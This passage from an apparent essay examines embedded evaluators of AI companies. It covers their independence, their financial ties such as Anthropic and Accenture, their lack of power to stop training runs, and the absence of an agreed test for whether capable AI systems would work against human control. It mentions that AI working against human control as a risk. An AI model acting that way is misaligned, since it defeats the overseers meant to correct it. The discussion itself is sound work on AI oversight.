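Zvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of Altman's promise. He points out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This is a serious gap if the evaluators are to act as a check on the company's leaders, who decide whether to follow those practices.

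Financial ties can also weaken evaluators' independence. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Observers can still influence how a company uses its models, because a damaging report may lead managers, customers or a government to act. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. Evaluators would become something like custodians only if they held a share of a key or had an enforceable right to stop a training run.

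They would also need a sound basis for using that power. A nuclear custodian can compare the code in an order with the one in his safe, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have yet to agree on how to test whether more capable AI systems would work against human control. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although they considered the agents' judgment much worse than a human's. At Anthropic, METR's staff and the company's own researchers studied much of the same evidence and were still unsure how to interpret it.
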